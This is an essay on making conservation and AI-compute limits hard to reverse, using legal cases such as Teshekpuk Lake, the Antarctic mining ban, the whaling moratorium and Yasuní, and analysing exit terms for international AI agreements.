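The rule also does little to stop a legislature that wants a rollback, since an ordinary majority is enough to pass one. In 2021 Rondônia's legislature voted to remove most of the Jaci-Paraná reserve, where ranchers had illegally turned much of the forest into pasture. The state's high court struck down the law later that year.

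### Rights held by someone outside government

A government can also give up some of its power to reverse a limit. In a conservation easement, a landowner permanently gives up certain rights, such as the right to build or mine, and a land trust or public body gains the right to enforce the restriction, which also binds everyone who later buys the land. The restriction doesn't need a legislature to defend it, but the land trust or public body can fail to do so.

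In 1993 the owner of a Wyoming ranch of about 1,000 acres gave Johnson County an easement over it. The next owners learned that a company planned to extract gas from coal beds under the ranch, and asked the county to end the easement. The county agreed in 2002. A local resident sued, but in 2007 the state supreme court ruled that he had no right to bring the case and suggested that the attorney general might have that right. The attorney general then sued, and a settlement restored the easement.

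Easements can also end without the holder's consent. Under US tax rules, a court may extinguish a donated easement if an unexpected change makes its conservation purpose impossible or impractical. A rise in the value of the land or its minerals is usually not supposed to be enough for a court to do this. When a court does extinguish an easement, the holder receives a share of the proceeds from any sale and must spend it on similar conservation. A government can also take an easement for a road or reservoir if it pays compensation.

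A case from northern Alaska tests this form against a determined national government. When the Biden administration approved the Willow oil project, it promised lasting protection for a caribou herd that the project would disturb. In December 2024 it gave a local group, Nuiqsut Trilateral, a right-of-way over about 1 million acres of federal land near Teshekpuk Lake. The grant bars new oil leases there unless the group waives the ban for a particular project. A city government, a tribe and a village corporation formed the group, so its members would live with the effects of any project they allow.

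Trump's Interior Department cancelled the grant a year later and opened 82% of the surrounding petroleum reserve, including all of this land, to leasing. Oil companies wanted it much more than they wanted the Arctic refuge. A lease sale across the reserve in March 2026 drew more than $163 million in bids, some for tracts inside the protected area.

On 24 November 2026 a federal judge restored the grant. Alaska News' *Judge throws out Interior's cancellation of Nuiqsut group's Teshekpuk protection* (2026) reports that she rejected all three of the department's reasons for cancelling it, including the claim that the grant had improperly handed federal land management to outsiders. She found that the group's power to block projects came from a property right and that federal agencies still decided on permits.

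The grant has therefore survived a change of president that removed other limits on the same land. But it is only two years old, and the government may appeal. The judge also left open whether the department could cancel such a grant for better reasons.

Owning a right made it much easier to get a case heard. In August 2026 the same court dismissed environmental groups' challenge to Trump's reopening of Arctic waters to oil leasing. The judge found that the groups had not shown a "substantial risk of imminent harm", according to Law360's *Enviro Groups' Drilling Suit Lacks Imminent Harm, Judge Says*. They may be able to sue later, Farah (2026) notes in *Trump's offshore drilling revival survives early court challenge*.

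### Rules about how to loosen the rules

Some safeguards restrict how rollbacks happen without forbidding them. Golden Kroner and colleagues suggest that laws require legislators to debate each rollback separately from other policies. Several parties should have to approve it, including the level of government that created the protected area or a higher one. They also recommend impact studies, public consultation and maps of what would change.

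A separate vote would have mattered for the Arctic refuge, because few senators were going to reject a large tax cut over a wildlife refuge, but some might have voted differently on drilling alone. Requiring approval at the same level of government that created the protection would have done nothing for Bears Ears, since one president created it and another shrank it. Requiring approval at a higher level would have sent the decision to Congress.

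These rules have to come from a source that the legislature cannot easily override. If Congress passed a law requiring separate votes on rollbacks, a later budget law could make an exception. Many American state constitutions limit each bill to one subject, but the US Constitution places no such limit on Congress.

The principle of non-regression goes further, holding that governments should not weaken environmental protection at all. France added it to its environmental code in 2016. The law calls for constant improvement in light of current scientific and technical knowledge. A year later, France's highest administrative court used the principle to strike down part of a decree that exempted some sports and leisure projects from environmental assessment.

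France's principle of non-regression is in an ordinary law, so it restrains ministers more than parliament. In 2020 parliament temporarily allowed sugar-beet growers to use pesticides that it had earlier banned, and the Constitutional Council upheld the law. Brazil's Supreme Court has treated non-regression as following from the constitution, so it could use the principle against Rousseff's measure even after Congress had approved it.

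### The same forms applied to AI

The table sets out who could undo an American AI limit in each form, and how that would most likely happen.

| Form of the limit | Who could undo it | Most likely way for it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone, in a day | A new president takes office |
| Agency rule | The agency, usually after public notice and with reasons, or Congress and the president | The agency stops enforcing it while it prepares a repeal |
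| Federal law | Both houses of Congress and the president | A clause in a budget or defence bill |
| State constitution, or a law passed by voters | The state's voters | A federal law overrides it |
| Right held by an outsider | The holder or a court, or the government if it pays | The holder waives it, or a court rejects the holder's right to sue |

Biden's 2023 order illustrates the first row, since Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. An agency rule is usually harder to withdraw, because opponents can sue and a court can reject the agency's reasons for doing so, as happened at Teshekpuk Lake. Export controls are an exception. The law behind them exempts the Commerce Department from most of the usual duties to consult the public and defend its reasons in court, so rules on chip sales are nearly as easy to withdraw as an executive order.

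A federal compute limit would have the kind of protection that the Arctic refuge had. As long as the Senate keeps its 60-vote rule for most bills, enacting or repealing the limit would normally take broad support. The danger is again reconciliation, because those bills need only a simple majority. Senators can challenge a clause in a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. Drilling could be included because leases bring in money.

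A flat ban on training above a ceiling would have no obvious connection to the budget, but selling expensive licences to exceed the ceiling would create one, since selling more of them would raise revenue. Legislators can also create a connection, as supporters of the proposed ban on state AI laws did in 2025 when they tied it to federal broadband money so that it could stay in that year's reconciliation bill. The Senate voted to remove it anyway. Anyone drafting a compute limit should probably keep licence revenue out of it.

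No one could realistically put a compute limit into the US Constitution, because 38 states would have to ratify it. States offer easier routes. In California, for example, the legislature cannot amend or repeal a law that voters passed by ballot initiative unless the initiative allows it or voters agree. The state's SB 53 is an ordinary law that the legislature can change, but an initiative imposing the same duties would bind later legislatures. Congress could still override the initiative by ordinary law.

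It also matters who can change the details of a limit. The EU's AI Act is a statute, but it lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. That power helps the Commission keep up with technology, but it leaves the threshold less protected than the rest of the Act.

An outside right is the hardest form to copy because AI models are not land, and a right to sue that exists only in a statute disappears if Congress repeals the statute. The person suing would also have to show harm. A federal court that found the danger from Arctic oil leasing too remote would be unlikely to accept a general fear of superintelligence as proof of harm.

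A contract or property right might do better. A city could approve a large data centre on condition that the owner accept a permanent restriction on training runs there, and give an independent body the right to enforce it. The restriction would cover only that site, so the developer could train elsewhere. But if several jurisdictions with scarce electricity and land did the same, a separate body would enforce each restriction, and no single amendment would remove them all.

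The choice of holder would matter a lot. Johnson County had little to lose by ending its easement, and a city that depends on taxes from a data centre would have a strong reason to waive the restriction. A second holder with no financial interest should therefore also be able to enforce the restriction.

### The case against tying later majorities' hands

It is hard to see why an earlier majority should stop a current majority of voters from ending a limit. The earlier majority may have known less, and those who live under its decision never had a say. Courts in Britain and the United States have long held that one legislature cannot bind the next by ordinary law.

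Because New York's forest preserve surrounds towns and villages, the whole state has had to vote on matters as small as a hamlet's water supply and a town's cemetery, and each change took years. In 2017 voters approved a 250-acre land bank that communities could use for certain health and safety projects without a new amendment.

With AI, delay could do much more harm. A New York amendment usually takes at least two years. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow sixteenfold in two years. A ceiling that turned out to be needlessly strict might hold back lifesaving medical research while the amendment is pending.

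The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule answered the democratic objection in 2002 by arguing that legislatures routinely bind their successors when they borrow money, sign contracts and build things that are expensive to remove, so a rule against binding laws singles out one method for no good reason. A legislature that permits a dangerous AI model may also leave its successors with fewer choices than one that forbids it.

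That second point depends on how dangerous the model is. People who think a catastrophe is likely will see entrenchment as keeping options open, while those who think it very unlikely will see only the drawback of a limit that nobody can lift. Better legal drafting cannot settle this disagreement, and both sides can use the same legal tools. In 2025 Montana passed a law that restricts the government's power to limit private use of computing. It is an ordinary law, but if a state put the same rule in its constitution, a compute limit there would need the voters' consent before it could take effect.

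Careful drafting can reduce the harm from a mistake. Legislators could make a limit easy to tighten and hard to loosen, as Brazil does with its parks. They could entrench the procedure for raising a ceiling, such as a separate vote after an independent safety review, and leave the ceiling itself out of the constitution. They could also let the entrenchment expire after ten years unless the next generation of voters renews it. However, opponents could organise around the expiry date, and they might need to win only once.

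## Setting the terms on which an international limit can end

No legislature or police force above governments can enforce a treaty on them. A government that regrets signing one can leave as its terms allow, break it openly or break it in secret. Its choice depends partly on the terms for ending the limit, which negotiators have to settle before anyone knows how dangerous frontier AI will be.

### Five kinds of ending

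If a treaty has no end date and no withdrawal clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally lets a party leave only with the consent of all the others. A fixed-term treaty ends on a set date unless the parties extend it. A review clause commits the parties to meet and reconsider the limit, but not to reach a particular conclusion. A relaxation condition loosens the limit once somebody has shown that a stated test has been passed. A withdrawal clause lets one party leave while the others stay bound.

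| Ending | Joining | Staying | Complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end date and no exit | Hardest, because a government cannot undo a mistake | Likely, because leaving means openly breaking the law | A party that regrets joining may cheat |
| Fixed term | Easier, because the cost has a known end | Likely until the date, then doubtful | Parties may prepare for the expiry |
| Review | Slightly easier | Depends on who must agree to a change | Parties may manoeuvre before the review |
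| Relaxation condition | Easier for those who trust whoever judges it | Likely while the condition looks achievable | Parties work to meet the condition, or to appear to |
| Withdrawal by one party | Easiest | Least certain | An unhappy party can leave instead of cheating |

These are deductions from what each party stands to gain or lose, and real treaties often combine several of the five.

A withdrawal clause makes a treaty easier to sign but more likely to collapse. Suppose two rival powers have a 30% chance of signing a 20-year treaty with no exit, which would certainly last the full term if signed. On average, that gives 6 years of restraint. If a withdrawal clause doubles the chance of signing to 60% but adds a 5% risk each year that one power leaves and the treaty collapses, the average rises to about 7.3 years, so the clause is worth having. If the yearly risk is 10%, the average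 is only about 4.7 years, and the clause does more harm than good.

### The Antarctic mining ban and the year 2048

In 1988 the states that govern Antarctica agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining there under strict rules. The next year Australia announced that it would not sign, and France sided with Australia. In October 1991 the same states adopted a ban instead. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), or Madrid Protocol, is a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

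This ban has no expiry date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the idea of a 50-year ban "a common misconception". In 2016 the treaty states passed a resolution that tried to correct it, as the programme's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) describes.

The belief comes from Article 25, which makes the ban slightly easier to change after 2048. Until then, the consultative parties, which are the states with a vote on Antarctic affairs, can lift the ban only unanimously. From 14 January 2048, 50 years after the Protocol took effect, any one of them can call a conference to review it. If nobody calls one, nothing changes. To lift the ban through a conference, states would have to meet all of these requirements:

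- A majority of the Protocol's parties must vote for the change, including at least 20 of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991.
- The change must come with a binding set of rules for deciding whether any mining is acceptable, and on what conditions.
- Those rules must protect the interests of the states that claim Antarctic territory and of those that reject the claims.
- Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify the change, including all 26 of the original ones.

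Article 25 also lets any party leave the Protocol, on two years' notice, if a conference adopts such a change and it has not taken effect within three years. Seven of the original 26 members could prevent such withdrawals by voting against the change. But once 20 of them had voted for it, a single original member could block the change by refusing to ratify it, and after three years every other party could give notice to leave. Even if a conference met and voted in 2048, nobody could leave by this route before 2053.

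The United States insisted on the exit because the administration of George H. W. Bush refused to sign a ban that no country could ever leave, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024). The Protocol could not take effect until all 26 states had ratified it, so an American refusal would have left no binding ban. The negotiators seem to have gained a crucial member by adding an exit that is slow and hard to use.

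The exit may already have a cost. Two scholars of Antarctic politics, Flamm and Hemmings (2022), in *Now and Never*, call the possible review a "twinkling green light" for mining and think it already affects how states behave. Russia's state geological company has surveyed the surrounding seas for years and in 2020 announced a potential 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas. It says the work is legal science. The Protocol exempts scientific research from the ban but does not define it, so the claim is hard to disprove. (A survey is also far from proof of a usable reserve.)

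In 2023 the 29 consultative parties reaffirmed the ban on mining in Antarctica, according to Daily Maverick's *The empire strikes ice* (2025). The ban's record is still weak evidence about AI, because mining there has never been profitable. Flamm and Hemmings argue that giving up something nobody has started is easier than stopping it later. Their argument supports banning kinds of AI that no one has yet built, but it gives little reason to expect limits to last on systems that already earn money.

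### The whaling moratorium

Whaling was already an industry when governments stopped it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision was closer to a pause than a permanent ban, because it committed the Commission to keep the limits under review based on the best scientific advice, and to assess their effects and consider other limits by 1990.

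The moratorium has now lasted 40 years. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) requires three-quarters of the votes cast to raise or lower a catch limit. Supporters of the moratorium had one vote more than they needed in 1982, and since then their opponents have needed three-quarters to end it. The Commission has 89 members, so if all of them voted, 23 could keep the moratorium in place. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution at the Commission's autumn 2026 meeting that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but Grenada withdrew it on the last day.

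Whaling countries have some reason to feel cheated. The Commission's scientists developed a cautious method for setting catch limits, and the chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 when members declined to adopt it. The Commission accepted the method a year later but never agreed on the inspection rules that had to accompany it. Opponents had reason to insist on inspection because the Soviet Union had secretly killed well over 100,000 whales in earlier decades while reporting much lower catches.

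Unhappy members have used every exit that the convention offers, and one that it doesn't mention:

- **Objection.** A government that objects to a new limit within about 90 days is exempt from it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but those of Norway and Russia still stand, according to the treaty record *Amendments To The Schedule*. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993.
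- **Research permits.** A government can allow its own citizens to kill whales for science, in whatever numbers it thinks fit. Japan did this for three decades and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme was not for scientific research.
- **Withdrawal.** A government that gives notice by 1 January can leave on 30 June. Japan left in 2019, began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.
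- **Leaving and rejoining.** Iceland, which had not objected in 1982, left in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the regulation of whaling* lists protests from 19 governments, and Portugal pointed out that Iceland had missed its chance to object. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006 anyway. The Madrid Protocol bars reservations altogether.

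Three countries still hunt whales despite the moratorium, as Kämmerer (2026) notes in *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), a campaign group, counted 38,539 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986, or about 1,200 a year. Whalers killed nearly 3 million during the twentieth century. The moratorium does not explain the whole difference, because catches had already fallen as whales became scarce. Still, it has survived several defections.

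Norway's whale hunt gives Germany no reason to start whaling. But if a major power left an AI agreement, its rivals would fear falling behind and might leave within months, so the limit might not survive.

### World Heritage status and the Arabian Oryx Sanctuary

An international agreement can also leave national law unchanged. Oman's Arabian Oryx Sanctuary joined UNESCO's World Heritage List in 1994. Countries that nominate sites promise to protect them but keep full control of the land, and the World Heritage Committee cannot overrule a boundary change. Its strongest penalty is to take a site off the list.

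When Oman cut the sanctuary by 90% in 2007 to make way for oil and gas work, the committee removed it from the World Heritage List, the first time it had removed any site. The penalty could hardly deter anything by then, because Oman had already made its decision and the herd had fallen from 450 animals in 1996 to 65, according to UNESCO. A government willing to lose World Heritage status can in effect leave whenever it likes. Some governments care more about the status than others, and campaigners have used it effectively elsewhere, as at Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

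An AI agreement that relied on reputation alone would be in much the same position. A developer's home government could raise its own limit, and the other signatories could only expel it from an agreement it no longer wanted.

### Finke's five-year agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) tries to work out exit terms for a compute limit signed by China and the NATO countries. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so reputation is the main reason to comply.

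The paper surveys eight earlier arms-control and environmental agreements, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one. None includes conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. Most of their exit terms cover states that want to leave early. Anyone writing relaxation conditions for AI therefore has little to copy. The two conservation treaties above come closer than most to providing a model. The Madrid Protocol requires rules for mining to be in place before the ban can be lifted, and the whaling moratorium set a deadline for a scientific assessment. Neither provision has yet led to any relaxation.

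Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance. An accurate condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it. A condition preserves sovereignty if governments keep a plausible way out. It is verifiable if everyone can tell when it has been met. The fourth criterion is precedent, because governments may trust a condition more if a similar one has worked before. The table gives Finke's grades.

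| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
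| A condition that the parties write later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The order depends partly on how close the race is. Finke assumes that American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months, and reasons that a bigger lead lets governments prioritize accuracy over verifiability. The lead may be shrinking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That comparison covers only released models, but if the race is this close, governments will probably want conditions that are easy to check.

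Only progress in safety and preparedness scores high on accuracy, and it is very hard to define. In one of Finke's examples, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none of them got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. When the developers opened a version of the system to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Under a treaty that counted the first result as proof of safety, the limit would have loosened too early.

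Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage them. A lack of incidents while the limit is in force is also poor evidence about the more powerful systems that would be built after it ends.

Finke proposes restricting AI first and writing the conditions for relaxing the restriction later. Signatories would accept a compute limit for five years and set up an organisation to propose those conditions, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The governments themselves would have to agree to the conditions, so that the organisation could not impose rules that were too lax or too strict. If they failed to agree within five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. Any party could withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice.

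The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (separate from the Vienna Convention on treaty law). It committed governments mainly to research, and two years later they agreed to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Both treaties allow withdrawal, but no country has left either. Finke reverses the order because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

This is a sensible way to begin when nobody can yet define safety, but it leaves the most important criterion ungraded. The scheme's accuracy depends on a condition governments may never manage to write.

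### What happens if the parties cannot agree

The length of the term may matter less than what happens at the end of it if the governments are deadlocked. Arms control offers three examples with different rules:

| Treaty | Rule at the end of the first term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Any party could end it for everyone, with two years' notice | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936, on the first date allowed |
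| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | After 25 years, a majority would choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for fixed periods | The parties made it permanent in 1995 |
| New START (2010) | The United States and Russia could extend it by up to five years, if both agreed | They extended it in 2021, and it expired in 2026 with no successor |

Three treaties are too few to prove a rule, and relations between the parties mattered enormously in each. But the treaties fit the experience with whaling, where a pause has lasted 36 years past its review date because a minority can keep it in place.

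Finke's agreement has the opposite default and ends if the governments deadlock. A government that expects to win an unrestricted race could reject every proposed condition and use the wait to prepare. If the limit covers training runs but not chip purchases, companies could buy enough chips to exceed the ceiling many times over on the day it ends. Finke accepts that developers could prepare for the expiry and suggests that the agreement might need extra restrictions to stop them.

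If the ceiling stayed in place after a deadlock, governments that wanted it lifted would gain nothing by stalling, but a government that never wanted the limit to end could stall to keep it. Fewer states would sign, and some might leave as Japan and Iceland did. A compromise would be to raise the ceiling automatically by a modest amount, such as doubling it each year, until the parties agree on something better. Frontier compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so neither side would get all it wanted by refusing to negotiate.

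### Four months' notice

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a single scenario, in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts to build a data centre. The quickest build of a frontier data centre had taken about four months, so a signatory that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to respond by the time the building was finished. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010.

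The calculation leaves no margin for error. If intelligence agencies took two months to notice the construction site, signatories would stay bound for two months after the outsider was ready. Finke acknowledges that faster building would have the same effect.

A signatory that only wanted to get ahead could also use the clause, because each government decides for itself what counts as extraordinary. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. That treaty requires three months' notice (Finke gives six), but North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of the notice in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. Many governments still do not accept that it has left.

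A longer notice period protects the governments that stay in an agreement but makes it harder for those that feel forced to leave. The whaling convention eases this conflict. When one government gives notice, the others have a month to give their own, and those that do can leave on the same day as the first. With this rule in an AI agreement, no signatory would have to stay bound after a rival that gave notice first had left.

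Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a mixed precedent. It had no general right of withdrawal during its first 14 years or so, which supports Finke's point, but Japan ended it as soon as the terms allowed. (Finke's account puts Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period, which is a mistake.)

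Its successor, the London Naval Treaty of 1930, offers a better way to deal with outsiders. Its "escalator" clause let a party that felt threatened by an outsider's new warships exceed its own limit after telling the others by how much and why. The others could then expand in proportion. An AI agreement could likewise let signatories raise the limit just enough to match an outsider, while keeping inspections and the rest of the agreement in force. Such a clause can still loosen a limit considerably. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States used a similar one to raise the maximum size of battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

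### Planning for the deal to collapse

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a story. In the story, the United States and China make a deal, pause AI development and later restart it, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan includes arrangements to undo the build-up of compute if the deal collapses.

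Those arrangements, which have no equivalent in Finke's agreement, matter because Plan A lets the world's stock of computing power grow while governments try to slow algorithmic progress. If the deal ended without them, both countries would resume their race with many more chips than they had at the start. Undoing the build-up would return them closer to their original positions, so neither would gain as much by leaving.

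The arrangements have to work just when the two governments have stopped trusting each other. A country that wanted to win the race would refuse to give up its chips, so the other side would need a way to disable or seize them without that country's cooperation. Removing the chips would also leave researchers with the knowledge they had gained in the meantime.

Readers of the group's announcement raised related problems. One asked how the deal could remain stable if researchers learned to build superintelligence with very little compute, since each government could then run it secretly. Another preferred to restrict the chip supply heavily while letting methods improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. If the deal then collapsed, there would be fewer chips to race with but better methods for using them.

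### Permanent limits, dated pauses and the cost of waiting

People who want to ban advanced AI until somebody has shown it is safe see no reason to expect safety by a particular date. Keeping the limit a year too long would lose the world a year of benefits, but lifting it a year too early may cause permanent harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement takes this approach, as does the proposal for a halt until humanity has "justified confidence" that AI will not cause a catastrophe. But the whaling moratorium shows that without a judge both sides trust, governments that expected a temporary limit may decide the condition will never be met and leave the agreement.

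Supporters of setting an end date for a pause think that governments are more likely to sign an agreement that has one, and that no such agreement will last for ever anyway. One commenter on Plan A reads the plan as an attempt to get as much safety research as possible out of a treaty that will eventually fail. But the date may come before the research has succeeded, when developers are most eager to resume.

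These two groups can disagree less than they seem to. Plan A also sketches a much longer halt, called Plan S. When a commenter argued for a blanket ban on new models, one of the plan's authors replied that Plan S "might even be better". Part of the disagreement is over how to use the extra decades. Another commenter wanted to raise human intelligence first. One of the plan's authors replied that this was unlikely to reach most people even within 30 years, and that some of the enhanced people might race to build superintelligence themselves.

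A third group objects to any lasting limit because of the harm it would do. AI may speed up medical research, and under a limit people will die of diseases that it could have helped to cure. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, argues that faster progress may raise the risk of catastrophe in the short run but lower the total risk, partly because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage of technology.

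A rough calculation shows how this affects how long a ban should last. Suppose that other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that safe advanced AI would remove them. A ten-year delay then adds about 2 percentage points of risk, and a fifty-year delay adds nearly 10. The delay reduces total risk only if it lowers the danger from AI by more than it adds from these other threats. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 30% could easily justify ten years and perhaps fifty, while someone who puts it at 1% could not justify even ten. Safety research may also yield less in later decades, which is a reason against a very long ban even for people who think the danger is high.

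Critics also worry that the governments enforcing a lasting limit would decide who got exemptions and might keep the most powerful systems for themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while all its other members give them up, and the parties made this arrangement permanent in 1995. Finke warns that a global AI project could become powerful compared with any one country. If the limit could end only after a particular state had joined the project, that state could keep the limit in force by staying out.

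Without a limit, though, power could still end up with whichever company or government first built a system that nobody else could match, so the choice is partly between trusting that winner and trusting the enforcers. A fixed term at least makes the enforcers ask for their powers again, while under a permanent limit everyone else has to find the votes to take those powers away.

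## Paying for restraint and building support for it

Defending a limit and ending one both take money, time and votes. The people who would gain from ending it are often few and well organised, while the benefits of keeping it are spread thinly across many people. Suppose a park is worth $10 a year to each of 10 million people, and a mine inside it would earn one company $50 million a year. The park is worth twice as much as the mine, but the company could sensibly spend millions on lobbying, while each person has reason to spend at most $10 a year defending the park. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in 1965.

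One remedy is to ensure that specific people would lose money or rights if the limit ended. The Alaskan group that held a right over the land near Teshekpuk Lake had a reason to sue and the standing to do it. Conservationists have also tried paying governments, setting up funds that pay only under agreed conditions, and giving local people control of the land or an income from it.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

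The Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields in Ecuador's Yasuní National Park hold roughly 850 million barrels of oil. Two Indigenous peoples, the Tagaeri and the Taromenane, live in and around the park and avoid contact with outsiders. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave the oil in the ground indefinitely if other countries contributed $3.6 billion, half of what his government estimated the oil would earn.

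From 2010 donors could pay into a trust fund that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) administered. Anyone who gave at least $50,000 would receive a certificate promising repayment if Ecuador went after the oil. By 2013 donors had pledged $336 million and delivered $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the target, according to Bucaram, Fernandez and Grijalva (2016), in *Sell the oil deposits!* (Americas Quarterly puts the pledges at only $116 million.)

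Correa cancelled the offer on 15 August 2013. PBS NewsHour's *Ecuador Pulls Plug on Innovative Cash-for-Conservation Plan in Amazon* (2013) quotes him as saying, "The world is a great hypocrisy." The National Assembly then declared drilling there to be in the national interest, which overrode the ban on extraction in national parks.

The shortage of money is the simplest explanation. Every country would benefit from lower carbon emissions whether or not it paid, so each had a reason to let others pay. The United States, China and Japan gave nothing. The 2008 financial crisis came a year after the launch. Ramón Sánchez (2025), in *The Yasuní‑ITT Initiative*, adds that rich countries feared a precedent, because many other states with oil or minerals under their forests could have asked for the same deal. He doubts that donors would have paid half the oil's value on any terms.

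The guarantee was also weak. UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund* shows that the certificates earned no interest and that Ecuador's government would repay most donors itself, on terms still to be agreed with each. Breaking its promise not to drill would therefore have cost the government no more than repaying an interest-free loan. At the 9% discount rate Ecuador used for its own planning, repaying $100 after ten years costs the equivalent of $42 today. Correa also openly kept a "plan B" to drill, and he could not bind his successors.

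The third problem was the price. Bucaram and colleagues trace the figure to a forecast that Ecuador would produce 36 million barrels a year for 25 years, sell them at $32 each and spend $12 each on production. That gives a profit of $720 million a year, worth a little over $7 billion in total at a 9% discount rate, and half of that is about $3.6 billion. But American crude already cost around $72 a barrel in 2007. If Ecuador had received $70 and nothing else in the forecast had changed, the oil would have been worth about $20 billion. (Ramón Sánchez gives a different basis for the same total, a market price of $61.21 in May 2009.)

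Bucaram and colleagues used newer estimates of reserves, costs and prices to recalculate the government's income from drilling. The table gives the present value of that income in billions of dollars.

| Oil price per barrel | Discount rate of 6% | Discount rate of 9% | Discount rate of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| $80 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| $91.70 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 10.1 |

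They conclude that $3.6 billion could never have given Ecuador enough reason to keep its promise, because it is less than every figure in the table. This test is too strict, because UNDP's terms asked donors for at least half of the government's lost income, so Ecuador was offering to give up the rest. Polls also found that more than 80% of Ecuadorians supported the plan. But $3.6 billion would have covered even half of the income in only one of the nine cases, which assumed the cheapest oil and the highest discount rate.

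With a fixed sum, both sides knew what they were agreeing to. But when the oil price rose, Ecuador stood to gain more from breaking its promise, while the payment for keeping it stayed the same. Ecuador had hoped that donors could one day trade their certificates as carbon credits, but carbon prices collapsed from 2011, reducing the certificates' potential value. Bucaram and colleagues estimate that certificates sold at carbon-market prices would most likely have raised between $109 million and $449 million.

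The lack of money ended the scheme. Donors delivered only $13.3 million, so Correa would probably have cancelled it even if he had asked for the right price. The weak guarantee may have put some donors off. The low price would have become a serious problem only if the money had arrived.

Bucaram and colleagues propose that a group of countries buy or lease the right to extract the oil, at a price tied to the oil market, and leave the oil in the ground. The holders of the right would then want the oil to stay there. That would be a stronger guarantee than a certificate, but Ecuador's constitution makes underground resources inalienable property of the state, so a sale would be legally difficult. A later government could also cancel the right, as the Interior Department tried to do at Teshekpuk Lake.

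### A referendum without anyone to enforce it

Ecuadorians later voted to leave the oil in the ground without being paid for it. The referendum, held on 20 August 2023, passed by more than 5.2 million votes to 3.6 million, according to Mongabay's *Ecuador referendum halts oil extraction in Yasuni National Park* (2023). The Constitutional Court gave the government one year to withdraw from the oilfields.

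The government closed the first of 247 wells in August 2024, the month of the deadline. Closing all of them would take about five and a half years under its plan, according to Mining Weekly's *Ecuador starts to shut down oil drilling on nature reserve*. The Waorani leader Juan Bay told Mongabay that the government had closed ten by May 2026 (*Ecuador failing to end Yasuni oil drilling*, 2026). At that pace, closing the rest would take about 40 years.

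The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also ordered Ecuador to stop drilling in the block, to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador government defies court ordered oil ban* (2026) found that the wells still produced over 44,000 barrels a day, 9.4% of the country's crude oil in 2025. The government had put off closure until 2029, saying that closing the block at once would harm the economy. By August 2026 it had moved the date to 2034 in its plan before the Constitutional Court, according to Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026). Two members of YASunidos, which campaigned for the referendum, had paid fines of about $18,000 over an error in the group's financial reports that the group puts at 39 cents. In October the government announced another oil auction for the end of the year.

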